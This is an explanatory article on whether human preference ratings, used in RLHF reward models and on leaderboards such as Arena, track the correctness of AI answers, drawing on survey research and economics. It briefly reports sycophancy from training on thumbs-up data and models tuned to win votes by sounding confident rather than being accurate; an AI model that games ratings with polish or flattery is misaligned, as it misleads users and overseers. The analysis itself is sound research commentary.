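# Human preference ratings as a signal of answer correctness in AI training and evaluation

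## How people rate AI answers and how the ratings are used

A preference rating is a person's judgement of which of two AI answers is better, or of how good a single answer is. Companies that build chatbots collect many of these ratings and use them to train and rank language models, the systems that write the answers. Raters usually do not have to check any facts. An answer is correct if its claims are true or its solution is right, regardless of what anyone thinks of it. Training moves a model toward the kind of answer that people rate highly, whether or not it is correct, so it matters in practice how well ratings indicate correctness.

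### Where the ratings come from

The simplest rating is a click on the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under a chatbot's reply. The click doesn't record a reason, so a thumbs-down may mean a wrong date, a refusal or an irritating tone. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two uses of these clicks in ChatGPT. Before a launch, the company gives a candidate model to a small number of users and looks at their thumbs ratings, their choices between answers shown side by side, and their patterns of use. In an April 2025 update, it also used the thumbs data as an additional training signal. OpenAI lists "are the answers correct" and "do users like them" as separate considerations in designing such signals.

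Public leaderboards collect blind pairwise votes. The best known is Arena, which opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. A visitor types any question, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for one answer, "tie" or "both are bad". The models' names appear after the vote, and according to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before then count toward the ranking. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) write in *Chatbot Arena* that the site asks only for a comparison because they found it hard to set one consistent grading rubric for so many different users. Each voter therefore decides what "better" means. By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 people.

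Scale AI, a company that sells data for AI training, runs a rival leaderboard inside its own chat application. Its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes how the software occasionally interrupts a conversation to offer the user two answers, one from the model already in use and one from another model. About 60% of participants had made three or fewer comparisons, and 88.6% of users had a college degree. They are still mostly lay raters for this purpose, because a law degree doesn't help someone judge an answer about drug doses.

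To get ratings from paid raters, a developer hires a data vendor and agrees with it on written instructions, which the vendor's workers follow when they compare answers. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes these instructions as intricate documents full of corner cases and priorities. A smaller contract costs about $500,000 and provides weekly batches of data for about six weeks. The developer can expect to discard more of the early batches than of the late ones. Raters commonly place each pair of answers on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Most developers then drop the strength of the preference and keep only the winner.

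Some developers ask for a score on a single answer instead. The top mark on Lambert's sample scale goes to an answer that is "correct, clear, and notably helpful". Correctness is at least part of that wording, but one number covers all three qualities, so nobody can tell from a 3 which of them the rater found lacking. Lambert also leaves open whether professional raters follow their instructions or their own values. Outsiders have little evidence on this question because, as he notes, no open model as of 2026 has come with its full human preference data and an account of how its makers collected them.

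### From a rating to a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to train on ratings. In Lambert's outline, developers first train a language model that can follow a user's question. They then collect preferences and use them to fit a reward model, a second model that predicts how highly people would rate a new answer. Finally, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model stands in for the human raters, who could never read everything the language model writes during training.

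To get from votes to scores, developers and leaderboards alike use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula of 1952 for paired comparisons. Each competitor has one score, and the gap between two scores fixes the chance that one beats the other:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

Here a and b are the scores of A and B. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change these chances.

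Suppose a rater prefers answer A to answer B. The training record holds the question, the chosen answer and the rejected one. If the reward model, early in its training, scores A at 0.2 and B at 0.5, the formula gives A a 43% chance of winning. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the rater's actual choice, about 0.85 here. Training then raises A's score and lowers B's. When the scores reach 0.9 and 0.3, A's chance of winning is 65% and the penalty is 0.44. Over many thousands of records, the reward model learns whatever features tend to distinguish chosen answers from rejected ones.

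The record doesn't show whether either answer is correct. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often not correct, since the rater only preferred it to the alternative shown, and both may be wrong. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes a reward model as "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device".

RLHF is now one of several training stages. AI systems supply some of the preference data, but developers do not publish how much. For mathematics and code, developers also use verifiable rewards, which are signals from automatic checks, such as whether code passes a test.

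### From a vote to a leaderboard score

A leaderboard applies the same formula to models instead of single answers. Arena first used Elo ratings, the chess system, which adjusts a player's score after every game and gives recent games more weight. It switched to Bradley-Terry in December 2023 because most models, unlike chess players, stay the same over time, and it had the full history of votes. Bradley-Terry ignores the order of the votes and finds the set of scores that makes all the recorded votes together most probable. A tie counts as half a win and half a loss.

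Leaderboards usually print the result on the chess scale, where the formula becomes P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)), with D for the difference in points. The 400 is a historical accident. American chess players already treated 200 points as the width of a class, and Arpad Elo, who devised the system, chose the scale so that a lead of 200 would mean roughly a 75% chance of winning, as the University at Buffalo's *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024) recounts. Turned round, the formula gives the points for any win rate p:

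D = 400 × log10(p / (1 − p))

A model that wins 65% of its votes against another therefore leads it by 400 × log10(0.65/0.35), or about 108 points. The zero point is arbitrary. Scale AI sets Meta's Llama 4 Maverick at 1,000 and scores other models relative to it. Both leaderboards can also apply style control, a statistical adjustment for length and formatting.

Leaderboard votes reach model developers. Arena lets companies test unreleased models on its visitors under code names, and it shares conversations with the companies that make the models after removing identifying details. LMArena told its users that their preferences had "already changed how models are trained" and which ones get released. This is the site's own claim, but the testing of unreleased models makes it plausible.

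### Correctness, presentation and timeliness

A voter who compares two answers reacts to several things at once, including presentation and timeliness. Presentation is everything about an answer that can change while its claims stay the same, such as length, formatting, tone and confidence. Timeliness is how recent the information is. For example, an answer saying that Saturn has 82 confirmed moons was current in October 2019 but out of date by March 2025, when astronomers had confirmed 274.

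| Answer | Correctness | Presentation | Timeliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "274, as of March 2025." | correct | plain | recent |
| "Great question! As of March 2025, Saturn has a confirmed total of **274 moons**." | correct | polished | recent |
| "82, as of October 2019." | correct | plain | old |
| "Great question! As of March 2025, Saturn has a confirmed total of **247 moons**." | incorrect | polished | recent |

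The two polished answers differ only in a pair of swapped digits. A rater who does not look up the number can see the greeting, the bold type and the date, but not the error. Many raters would probably choose the polished 247 over the plain 274 because of its presentation, which has nothing to do with the number of moons.

Timeliness and correctness are easy to confuse because old answers are often wrong. "Saturn has 82 moons" was true in late 2019 and is false now, while "82, as of October 2019" is still true because it gives its date. A user who wants the current figure has good reason to rate both answers lower, but only the undated one contains a false claim.

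### How a majority can pick the wrong answer

A small model shows what happens when some raters notice an error and the rest go by appearance. It is an illustration with invented numbers and estimates nothing about real raters. A rater compares a correct answer with an incorrect one. With probability d the rater notices the error and votes for the correct answer. Otherwise the rater decides on presentation, and on that basis picks the correct answer with probability s. Then:

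P(correct answer wins) = d + (1 − d)s

Suppose 30% of raters notice the error (d = 0.3) and the two answers look equally good to the rest (s = 0.5). The correct answer then wins with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. On a leaderboard, that is a comfortable lead of 108 points, even though 70% of raters missed the error.

If the incorrect answer has the better presentation and s falls to 0.2, the correct answer wins with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44. Although three in ten raters notice the error, the vote favors the incorrect answer by about 42 Elo points. Collecting more votes makes this worse in one respect, because it increases statistical confidence in the wrong result. A thousand votes would put the result within about three percentage points of 44%, and ten thousand within about one. A higher d would help. With s at 0.2, the correct answer gets a majority once more than 37.5%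 of raters notice the error.

By the same arithmetic, a win rate alone can't show how often raters notice errors. A result of 65% fits the case above, but it also fits a case where nobody notices the error and 65% of raters prefer the correct answer for its presentation (d = 0, s = 0.65), or one where 65% notice the error and everyone else prefers the other answer for its polish (d = 0.65, s = 0). To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to measure separately how often raters catch errors, or change the presentation while keeping the claims the same.

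Real raters don't always behave this way. Some mistake a true claim for an error, and some notice an error but still prefer the answer containing it because the rest is more useful. In both cases, the correct answer gets fewer votes.

### Agreement and validity

A common check on ratings is agreement, the share of cases in which two raters give the same judgement. Users of the ratings need validity, the degree to which a rating measures what people take it to measure, and high agreement does not guarantee it. Raters can agree closely and all be wrong, because they see the same bold type and confident tone and may lack the same knowledge. In the model above, suppose that nobody notices the error (d = 0) and that the incorrect answer looks far better (s = 0.05). Two raters will then agree 90.5% of the time, which most researchers would call excellent, but 95% of the votes will go to the wrong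 answer.

A better test is to compare voters with people who have checked the facts. Chiang and colleagues asked graduate students at Berkeley to rejudge 160 past comparisons between GPT-4-Turbo, then OpenAI's strongest model, and two weaker models. The students did not know which model had written which answer. They were told to check the claims with a search engine, and they spent three to five minutes on each pair. Arena's voters agreed with individual students in 72.8% to 83.1% of cases. The students agreed with each other in 79.4% of the cases involving one weaker model and 89.8% of those involving the other. Chiang and colleagues attributed the students' own disagreements mostly to questions with no single right answer, and most of the gap between voters and students to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. They concluded that the votes were of decent quality.

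That conclusion is fair for ranking models that far apart, but the agreement figures are high in good part because one model in each pair was much stronger. GPT-4-Turbo beat Llama-2-13B, a much smaller model, in 81.2% of the Arena voters' judgments and 89.4% of one student's. Two people voting at random at those rates would agree about 75% of the time, ignoring ties. The voters and that student agreed 72.8% of the time. The votes were more informative when GPT-4-Turbo faced GPT-3.5-Turbo. The voters and the other student agreed on 83.1% of those cases, compared with about 71% expected from random voting at their respective rates.

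## Four views of what a preference rating says about correctness

In the Berkeley students' check on Arena's votes, the level of agreement suggests that the votes carry information, and the errors that voters missed suggest that more careful raters would do better.

Researchers and companies have taken four broad positions on what preference ratings reveal about correctness. Some trust ratings in aggregate. Some think ratings reward answers for looking correct. Some attribute the problem to who does the rating. Others would ask raters only about what they can observe, and would use another method to check whether the answer is true.

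### What a vote is for

Part of the argument over ratings is not about correctness. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) separates three roles a rater can play. Raters may stand in for the developer, applying its standards to cases its staff have no time to read. They may provide evidence about facts, such as whether a claim is true. Or they may have the authority, as a representative sample of the public, to decide how a system should behave. In that last role, their vote settles the matter, as in an election, and it makes no sense to call the result mistaken.

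Arena's defenders treat its votes as having democratic authority as well as being evidence. In *$100M in eight months*, Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, likens taking part in the site to democracy and calls voting "the mechanism that allows us to represent people". Representing people is a good reason to collect votes on how blunt or chatty a chatbot should be. But Coyne would also require a representative sample, and Chiang and colleagues expected Arena's visitors to be mostly AI hobbyists and researchers. On questions of fact, such as how many moons Saturn has, a rating matters only as evidence.

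### Votes are informative in aggregate

The aggregation view holds that votes can be trusted in bulk, and the argument for it starts with the voters. Visitors to Arena type their own questions, so they know what they need from an answer, and some know the subject well enough to catch a mistake. LMArena adds that its voters are unpaid, can skip a vote when they are unsure, and take part out of genuine interest. It also says they include specialists whom developers could not hire through a data vendor.

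Individual voters still make mistakes. The next premise is that these mistakes are independent and have no common direction, so they cancel out as votes accumulate and leave the differences in quality that voters did notice. If so, a leaderboard's voters don't have to be careful as long as there are many of them. Suppose one model answers every question correctly and its rival answers them all wrong. If only 5% of voters notice and the rest split evenly, the correct model wins 52.5% of the votes, and about 1,500 votes are enough to tell that result from an even split. By January 2024, Arena had collected about 8,000 votes per model.

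Rating errors cancel out across questions. Each Arena vote is normally one visitor's opinion of a new pair of answers, so the argument supports conclusions about models but not about any single answer. Similarly, a reward model can learn what good answers have in common even if some of its training records have the wrong winner.

Chiang and colleagues cite their comparison with the Berkeley students as support, and the win rates are stronger evidence for their view than the agreement figures. Arena's voters preferred GPT-4-Turbo to GPT-3.5-Turbo in 76.3% of the sampled cases, while the two students preferred it in 82.5% and 89.4%. On the chess scale, these rates correspond to leads of about 203, 269 and 370 points. Random mistakes would produce this pattern, because they pull a win rate toward 50% without changing the winner. However, these models are so far apart that GPT-4-Turbo would probably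 have won even if voters had leaned somewhat toward the wrong answers, so the comparison does not test closely matched models.

Companies could also distort the totals by choosing which results to publish. Singh, Nan and colleagues, in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), found that a few developers had tested many private versions of a model on Arena, 27 in one case, and could withdraw scores they disliked. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the benefit is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that it shrinks to nothing as new votes come in. It added that any larger gain "has to come from substantial model improvements". But an improvement here means that voters like the model more, which is little evidence that its answers are more often correct.

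Singh and colleagues object to unfair procedure rather than to voting itself, and write that large-scale evaluation by users "Done Right Can Provide a Valuable Signal". Both sides had an interest in the dispute. The study grew out of the researchers' experience of submitting Aya Expanse, a model from the AI company Cohere, to Arena, according to a passage quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's blog. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Arena sells developers its visitors' assessments of their models, along with samples of the underlying feedback. Angelopoulos puts Arena's annualized revenue at more than $100 million.

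### Ratings reward the appearance of correctness

The appearance view starts from the time it takes to check an answer. At the Berkeley students' pace of three to five minutes a pair, checking Arena's first 240,000 votes would have taken 12,000 to 20,000 hours. A rater can take in an answer's length, layout and tone at a glance. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) argue in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* that raters look for shortcuts, so they rely more on fluency and complex wording than on facts, which take work to verify. Survey researchers call this satisficing, which means giving an answer that is good enough to move on. Even an intelligent person acting in good faith, with a casual question and two plausible answers, has little reason to spend five minutes on research before voting.

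Hosking and colleagues also suspect a halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression of an answer influences their judgement of its separate qualities. A rater who decides early that an answer is poor then expects to find errors in it. If they are right, a developer can't solve the problem by adding the question "Is this factually correct?" to the form, because the reply will partly reflect the rater's first impression. In their experiments, factual errors lowered overall ratings much less than refusals to answer did, and raters missed more errors in confidently worded answers.

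All raters see the same presentation, so the mistakes it causes go in the same direction and do not cancel out. Coyne notes that a majority vote on a matter of fact can be justified by the reasoning of Condorcet, an eighteenth-century mathematician who studied juries. If each of 101 independent voters has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if a persuasive wrong answer cuts each voter's chance to 40%, that falls to about 2%.

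The last premise is that developers respond to votes. It is usually easier to make a model's answers sound confident than to make them more accurate, so a company that trains or selects models by their ratings is likely to increase confidence more than accuracy. Critics of leaderboards often cite a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Arena described it as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025).

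Supporters of the appearance view can still find ratings useful. Hosking and colleagues call human evaluations "useful but imperfect proxies", and they think the difference between perceived quality and real usefulness will matter more as models become more powerful. There is good reason to expect this, because better models make fewer obvious mistakes, and the errors that remain are more likely to be ones a rater has to look up. Still, presentation is often part of what makes an answer good. Arena says that "Rewarding style is not an incorrect thing to do", since formatting and prose help people understand an answer, but it accepts that style becomes a problem when it hides errors.

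*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* has three authors, two of whom worked at Cohere, which trains its own models on human feedback. Their argument was therefore against a method their employer used, although Cohere also competes with the companies at the top of the leaderboards.

### A rating is as good as the rater

Surge AI accepts most of the appearance view but attributes the problem to who votes and under what conditions. In an essay on LMArena, it asks whether anyone would trust a medical system that ranked doctors by the votes of average internet users who had listened to each for two seconds. The implied argument is that finding an error takes knowledge of the subject, enough time to check and a reason to bother, and an open website guarantees none of these. Its volunteers get no reward for being careful, and according to Surge AI, nobody removes those who repeatedly fail to spot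 invented facts.

On the rater-quality view, statistics therefore can't fix the votes afterwards. An adjustment for length can remove the advantage of a long answer, but if no voter noticed that the answer was false, no formula can recover that fact from the votes. Surge AI calls such corrections "alchemy". On this view, developers should spend their money earlier, on raters who know the subject, on the time and search tools they need, and on checks that they are doing the work.

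Surge AI sells expert ratings to AI developers, so it earns money if they accept this conclusion. When the essay appeared, Arena was competing for some of the same budgets. *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*, Asplund's analysis for investors, contrasts companies that pay contractors and PhDs to grade answers with Arena, whose visitors do it for free. Surge AI says it disagreed with 52% of 500 votes it reviewed. It gives no measurement to support its claim that voters skim for two seconds, but its argument depends only on the weaker claim that most voters don't check the answers.

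Coyne, who has no commercial interest in the question, reaches a similar position. He argues that if raters are there to supply evidence about a fact, developers should choose people qualified to judge it, and may have to exclude those who lack the expertise. The same screening would defeat the purpose if raters are there to represent the public, because a panel of pharmacology experts, for example, can't also be typical of the population.

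A buyer of expert ratings still has to find out which raters are good. High agreement among raters is not enough to show this, as *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) also warns. Many developers test raters by mixing in gold questions, which are rating tasks whose right answer the developer already knows. Coyne observes that when the developer's own staff write the gold answers, the test measures how well raters reproduce the staff's judgement. The test can show that a rater is correct only if the gold answers are correct.

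It is also unclear whether expertise, time or a search engine helps raters most. Chiang and colleagues call the Berkeley students experts, but the students judged questions on any subject that visitors had raised, so time and a search engine may have helped them more than expertise did.

Arena responded to the demand for experts by looking for them among its own visitors. In November 2025 it opened Arena Expert, a ranking that uses only the hardest questions from expert users. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compares it with the general ranking, using scores adjusted for style. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and xAI's Grok 4.1 were nearly level in the general ranking, at 1,460 and 1,465. In the expert ranking Opus 4.5 led by 1,545 to 1,440, enough to win about 65% of direct comparisons. An open site evidently does attract some skilled voters. But both the voters and the questions changed between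 the two rankings, so the gap may come from more skilled voters or from harder questions that only one of the models handled well. The expert votes are still preferences, and Arena did not compare them with verified answers in this analysis.

### Ask people what they can observe, and measure correctness another way

The first premise of the separate-measurement view, taken from survey practice, is that respondents can report reliably on their own experience. In the CAHPS surveys of American health care, for example, patients report how often doctors explained things clearly but aren't asked whether the diagnosis was right. A chatbot user can likewise say whether an answer was easy to follow or addressed the question, but whether its claims are true doesn't depend on the user's experience.

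The second premise is that people answer questions even when they have no basis for an answer. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on a 1964 study in which the political scientist Philip Converse compared people's answers to the same political questions at different times. Many respondents' answers varied almost at random. They had replied to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Ghafouri and colleagues think some ratings of AI answers also have no basis, including ratings of greetings and routine factual replies.

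The option to skip a vote may not prevent this. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked at about 135,000 Arena votes from 2025 and found more than 1,000 in which the visitor had typed only a simple greeting. Visitors picked a winner in 79% of those, although the two replies often barely differed.

Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Each rater can be perfectly consistent, so a consistency test won't reveal that they are judging different things. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore conclude that researchers should establish what ratings measure before deciding how to combine them. They think people probably hold real preferences when one answer is plainly better, so they do not dismiss all ratings. Their argument is mostly about value judgements, such as harmfulness,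 so applying it to facts is partly an inference.

If a rating mixes what people can observe with what they can't, it makes sense to measure the two separately. Raters judge clarity and usefulness, and a more suitable method checks correctness, such as a calculation, a test of the code, a search of reliable sources or a specialist who judges one claim at a time. Arena now partly agrees. It says that "Manually fact-checking claims is slow and labor-intensive", so votes may not always reflect whether claims are true. According to Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026), the site introduced a factuality ranking on July 14, 2026. Visitors who switch it on see scores that give automated fact-checks a default weight of 25% and votes the rest. Arena describes the two signals as "largely orthogonal", meaning that a model's standing on one does little to predict its standing on the other.

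That statement is striking because Arena built its reputation on votes, but it has limits. *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) defines a factual claim as one that is true according to verifiable information from credible sources on the internet. The check doesn't cover opinions or anything that a web search can't confirm. A model can also avoid false claims by making very few claims, which is why Arena keeps the votes in the score.

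Someone must then decide how much a false claim should count against a pleasant and useful answer. That is a question about what people value, so a fact-checker can't settle it. Coyne's idea of raters with authority is relevant again here, and a representative group of users might reasonably choose a weight other than 25%.

### Which views fit together

Much of the disagreement is about d and s in the earlier formula d + (1 − d)s, where d is the share of raters who notice an error and s is the chance that the rest pick the correct answer anyway. People who trust votes in aggregate accept a low d as long as s stays near one half or above. Critics of leaderboards expect s to drop below one half when a wrong answer looks better, and to keep dropping as developers train models to win votes. Surge AI wants to raise d by changing the raters. Supporters of separate measurement would stop using votes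 to decide which answer is correct.

Several of these positions are compatible. Hosking and colleagues believe that ratings favor appearance, but they suggest a trained and well-rewarded pool of raters, or careful aggregation of several raters' judgements, as a partial remedy. Arena trusts votes as a measure of what people want and checks claims by other means. Two weeks after launching the factuality ranking, it released AutoEvals, which ranks models using reward models built from millions of its users' votes. Coyne recommends a similar division on principle, splitting the rating task into separate dimensions and choosing the raters, wording and counting method to suit each one.

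The views conflict on whether more votes from the same people bring a ranking closer to the truth. More votes help if voters' mistakes cancel out, but not if presentation pushes most voters the same way. The views also conflict on what to ask experts. Surge AI objects mainly to careless voters, so it could be satisfied by having careful specialists choose the better answer. A supporter of separate measurement would want the same specialists to mark each claim true or false, because even a pharmacist may prefer an answer with one wrong dose if everything else in it is more useful.

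Both sides can cite the same figure. Jung and colleagues used two AI models to grade answers to mathematical questions on Arena and kept only the cases where both graders agreed. When one answer was right and the other wrong, visitors chose the right one 74% of the time. That is far better than chance and would give a consistently correct model a comfortable lead. But visitors can often check a mathematical result, and the right answer still failed to win in about a quarter of these cases. The vote count also doesn't show how many visitors noticed the error. If those who missed it split evenly, about 48% of all visitors must have noticed it. If presentation drew four in five of those who missed it to the wrong answer, about 68% must have noticed it.

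### The factual questions in dispute

Evidence on the following questions can separate the views.

1. What can respondents judge at all? The case for separate measurement assumes that people report well on their own experience and poorly on accuracy. If ordinary respondents can assess accuracy too, there is less reason to take the question away from them.

2. Do raters notice factual errors? The aggregation view can survive if few do, but only while the other raters have no shared leaning. The appearance view requires that raters miss many errors, and that a confident or polished answer makes them miss more.

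3. How far do leaderboard votes follow accuracy, and how far do they follow length and formatting? If voters choose the more accurate model once presentation is equal, statistical adjustment may be enough. If they remain indifferent to accuracy, it can't help.

4. How do citations and recent information affect ratings? A citation gives raters a cheap way to check a claim, so it could make their votes more accurate. It could also work as decoration that they never open. A preference for recent information may reflect a real need for current facts or only the look of an up-to-date answer.

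5. What happens when models are trained to win ratings? If ratings track correctness, such training should make models more accurate. If they track appearance, models should become more convincing faster than they become correct.

6. Which individual raters can judge correctness? Surge AI's case is strongest if specialists catch errors that other people miss. If anyone with a search engine and five minutes does nearly as well, developers should pay for time instead of credentials.

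7. Can groups, quality checks and AI assistance make lay raters, those without special knowledge of the subject, reliable? Success would favor the aggregation view in a modified form and weaken the case for hiring experts. An AI assistant could also give every rater the same wrong hint, and then their mistakes would no longer be independent.

8. Can anyone measure correctness well apart from preference? Automatic checks have errors and blind spots of their own. The separate-measurement view depends on those being smaller than the errors of the raters they replace, on enough of the questions that people actually ask.

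## What survey researchers ask respondents to judge

In *Managing Data Quality in a Statistical Agency* (1999), Gordon Brackstone of Statistics Canada defined the quality of official statistics as fitness for use, which he divided into six dimensions. This standard is broader than accuracy, which had been statisticians' traditional concern.

| Dimension | A statistic has it if | Can users observe it directly? |
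|---|---|---|
| Relevance | it covers what users need to know | no |
| Accuracy | it correctly describes what the agency set out to measure | no |
| Timeliness | it comes out soon after the period it covers | yes |
| Accessibility | users can find it, obtain it and afford it | yes |
| Interpretability | it comes with an account of its concepts, methods and likely error | no |
| Coherence | it fits together with other statistics | no |

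The last column is based on Brackstone's remark that users can directly observe only timeliness and accessibility. A reader can see that a table covers March and came out in May, and knows how hard it was to find. He writes that accuracy "cannot be deduced just by looking at the numbers alone". An unemployment rate of 6.4% looks the same whether the interviewers reached a fair sample of households or missed most young households. Comparing the rate with other sources may help a little, but only the agency has the underlying records and knows how it collected them.

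Most factual answers from a chatbot are like this too. Nothing about the number 247 marks it as wrong for Saturn's moons. Timeliness is harder to judge in a chatbot's answer than in official statistics. A statistical agency knows which period its figures cover, but a chatbot can attach "as of March 2025" to an old or invented number, and the rater can't see whether the date is right.

Brackstone still recommends that agencies use advisory committees, satisfaction surveys and sales figures to learn whether a program covers the topics users need. The agency's own methodologists are responsible for estimating error, which they divide into bias, which pushes estimates in one direction, and variance, which scatters them at random. Collecting more data reduces variance but not bias. In these terms, people who trust leaderboard votes in aggregate think voters' mistakes are mostly variance, while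 their critics think much of the error is bias.

In the conference paper *How Important Is Accuracy?* (2001), Brackstone calls measuring timeliness "trivial" and measuring accuracy a significant task. Agencies edit out blatant errors because one absurd figure can damage trust in good ones, but "most inaccuracy is not blatant or visible". Users' trust in a figure therefore depends partly on its accuracy but more on the agency's reputation.

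People who rate AI answers often don't know which model wrote them. Arena's blind voting keeps visitors from favoring a famous brand, but it also keeps them from using what they know about which model tends to be right, so they have only the two texts to judge from.

Brackstone also argues that strength in other dimensions can't make up for poor accuracy. The dimensions are "in series, not parallel", so a failure in one can make a statistic useless. A rater giving a single preference rating, however, can let a clear layout and a friendly tone outweigh a wrong number.

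### What the CAHPS surveys leave out

The CAHPS surveys, from the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), ask American patients only about care that they have experienced or can observe. AHRQ's design rules, published in *Principles Underlying CAHPS Surveys*, limit the questions to matters on which the patient is "the best or only source of information". AHRQ's examples are whether a doctor communicated in a way the patient could understand and whether the patient felt treated with respect.

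Other questions are about events. *Association of Low-Value Care Exposure With Health Care Experience Ratings* reproduces several from the version for Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans. One is how often, in the last six months, patients saw the person they had come to see within 15 minutes of their appointment time. Another is how often they got urgent care as soon as they thought they needed it. Patients need to have checked the time and remember it fairly well to answer the first question, but neither question requires medical knowledge.

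The surveys generally leave out technical quality, such as whether the diagnosis was right or the treatment appropriate. AHRQ's *Frequently Asked Questions About the CAHPS® Program and Surveys* explains that judging it often requires detailed information about the patient's condition, procedures the patient doesn't directly observe, and outcomes that may appear only long after treatment. Researchers usually get this information from administrative records and medical charts.

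Patients can answer some questions about their medical treatment as well as questions about their experience. AHRQ notes that they can accurately report, for example, whether they had a flu shot. In *Are patient ratings of interactions with providers and health plans*, Yelin, Trupin and Yazdany (2014) used a telephone survey about lupus, a chronic disease of the immune system, that included 13 indicators of technical quality that patients can reliably report. Patients can evidently help measure technical quality if researchers ask about events the patients witnessed and decide separately which of those events make for good care.

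A questionnaire about AI answers could likewise ask about events, such as whether the answer named a source or whether the code ran when the user tried it.

CAHPS makes one exception to its preference for specific questions. According to *Does an “EZ” Survey Improve the Data Quality*, the version for doctors' offices has 31 questions, one of which asks patients to rate their provider from 0 (the worst provider possible) to 10. This item is the most like a preference rating, and its wording doesn't tell patients what to consider. *People with limiting long-term conditions report poorer experiences and more problems*, a study of hospital patients, suggests that such overall scores reflect something other than the details. Patients rated their care overall much more favorably than their answers to the detailed questions would suggest. The correlation between the overall rating and a score built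 from detailed questions was 0.463, which means the two shared only about 21% of their variation.

### Goods whose quality buyers cannot judge

A diagnosis that patients can't assess has what economists call credence qualities, which buyers can't judge even after use unless they pay for further information. Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the term in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973). The economist Phillip Nelson had already distinguished qualities that buyers can judge before they pay, such as the color of a shirt, from those they discover in use, such as the taste of canned fish. One of Darby and Karni's examples of a credence quality is the benefit of having an appendix removed. The patient feels the same after the operation whether the organ was diseased or healthy, and so can't tell whether the advice was good. Car repairs raise a similar difficulty, especially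 when the mechanic who finds the fault also charges for fixing it.

An AI answer usually has qualities of more than one kind. Anyone can see at a glance how long it is. A user who cooks the recipe finds out how it tastes. A program that runs may still have a security hole its owner never discovers. Whether an answer gives the right number of moons for Saturn is a credence quality for anyone who doesn't look it up, although looking it up is easy. Checking a claim about a rare drug's side effects may take a pharmacist.

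The timing of the vote also matters. Visitors to Arena can vote as soon as they have read two answers, often before cooking anything or running any code. Qualities that would show up only in use are then as hidden from them as credence qualities. A thumbs-down from a user the next day, after the recipe has failed, is better evidence than a vote cast right after reading the answer.

Reputation can discipline sellers of credence goods only if buyers eventually discover their mistakes. A driver whose car breaks down again may change mechanics, but one who paid for an unnecessary repair has a working car and may recommend the garage. Similarly, a user who never discovers an error in an answer has no reason to rate the next one more cautiously.

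### What people do with questions they cannot answer

Respondents seldom say when a survey question is too hard for them. *Response strategies for coping with the cognitive demands of attitude measures in surveys* (1991), by the psychologist Jon Krosnick, describes how they answer anyway. To answer a question carefully, people have to interpret it, search their memory for relevant information, combine what they find into a judgement and express that judgement using the options given. Respondents who satisfice cut this work short. In the weak form, they go through all the steps less thoroughly and may take the first acceptable option. In the strong form, they skip the search and the judgement and choose whatever looks easy to defend. They may agree with any statement, give every item the same score, or pick at random.

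Krosnick expected respondents to satisfice more when a task is difficult and when they are less able or less motivated to do it. All three conditions can apply to a rater who compares AI answers on an unfamiliar subject, although someone who needs the answer for a tax return has more reason to take care than someone trying out a new chatbot.

In a survey of the Cincinnati area for *Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs* (1980), George Bishop and colleagues asked about the "Public Affairs Act" of 1975, a law that did not exist. Interviewers told respondents that some people wanted to repeal the act and asked whether they agreed. About a third gave an opinion. When interviewers first asked other respondents, chosen at random, whether they had an opinion on the matter, about a tenth or less gave one.

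The replies were not entirely random. Less educated people were more likely to offer an opinion, and Bishop and colleagues argued that respondents drew on their general attitudes, such as how far they trusted others or the government. If a thousand people distrust government and know nothing about the act, their guesses will lean the same way instead of canceling out. Likewise, raters who can't tell which of two medical answers is right may fall back on a shared belief that doctors write in a formal style, and choose the more formal answer.

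Survey researchers removed most invented opinions by first asking people whether they had one, and AI developers could easily do the same. Visitors to Arena can skip a vote, but the site has no button for "I can't tell".

The halo effect is a different problem because it affects even people who are trying to answer. Edward Thorndike named it in *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings* (1920). He found that army officers' ratings of their men on physique, intelligence, leadership and character were correlated too highly and too evenly to be believable. The officers seemed to have let their general opinion of each man influence every rating.

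A high correlation doesn't prove a halo, because strong soldiers might really make better leaders. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson avoided this problem in *The Halo Effect* (1977) by filming two interviews with the same college teacher, who spoke English with a European accent. He was warm and friendly in one, and cold and distant in the other. Each of 118 students watched one of the films and rated him. Students who saw the warm version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent appealing, and those who saw the cold version found them irritating, even though his face and accent were the same in both. Students who saw the cold version also got the cause backwards, believing that his accent and manner had lowered their opinion of him and denying that their dislike had affected how they rated his accent.

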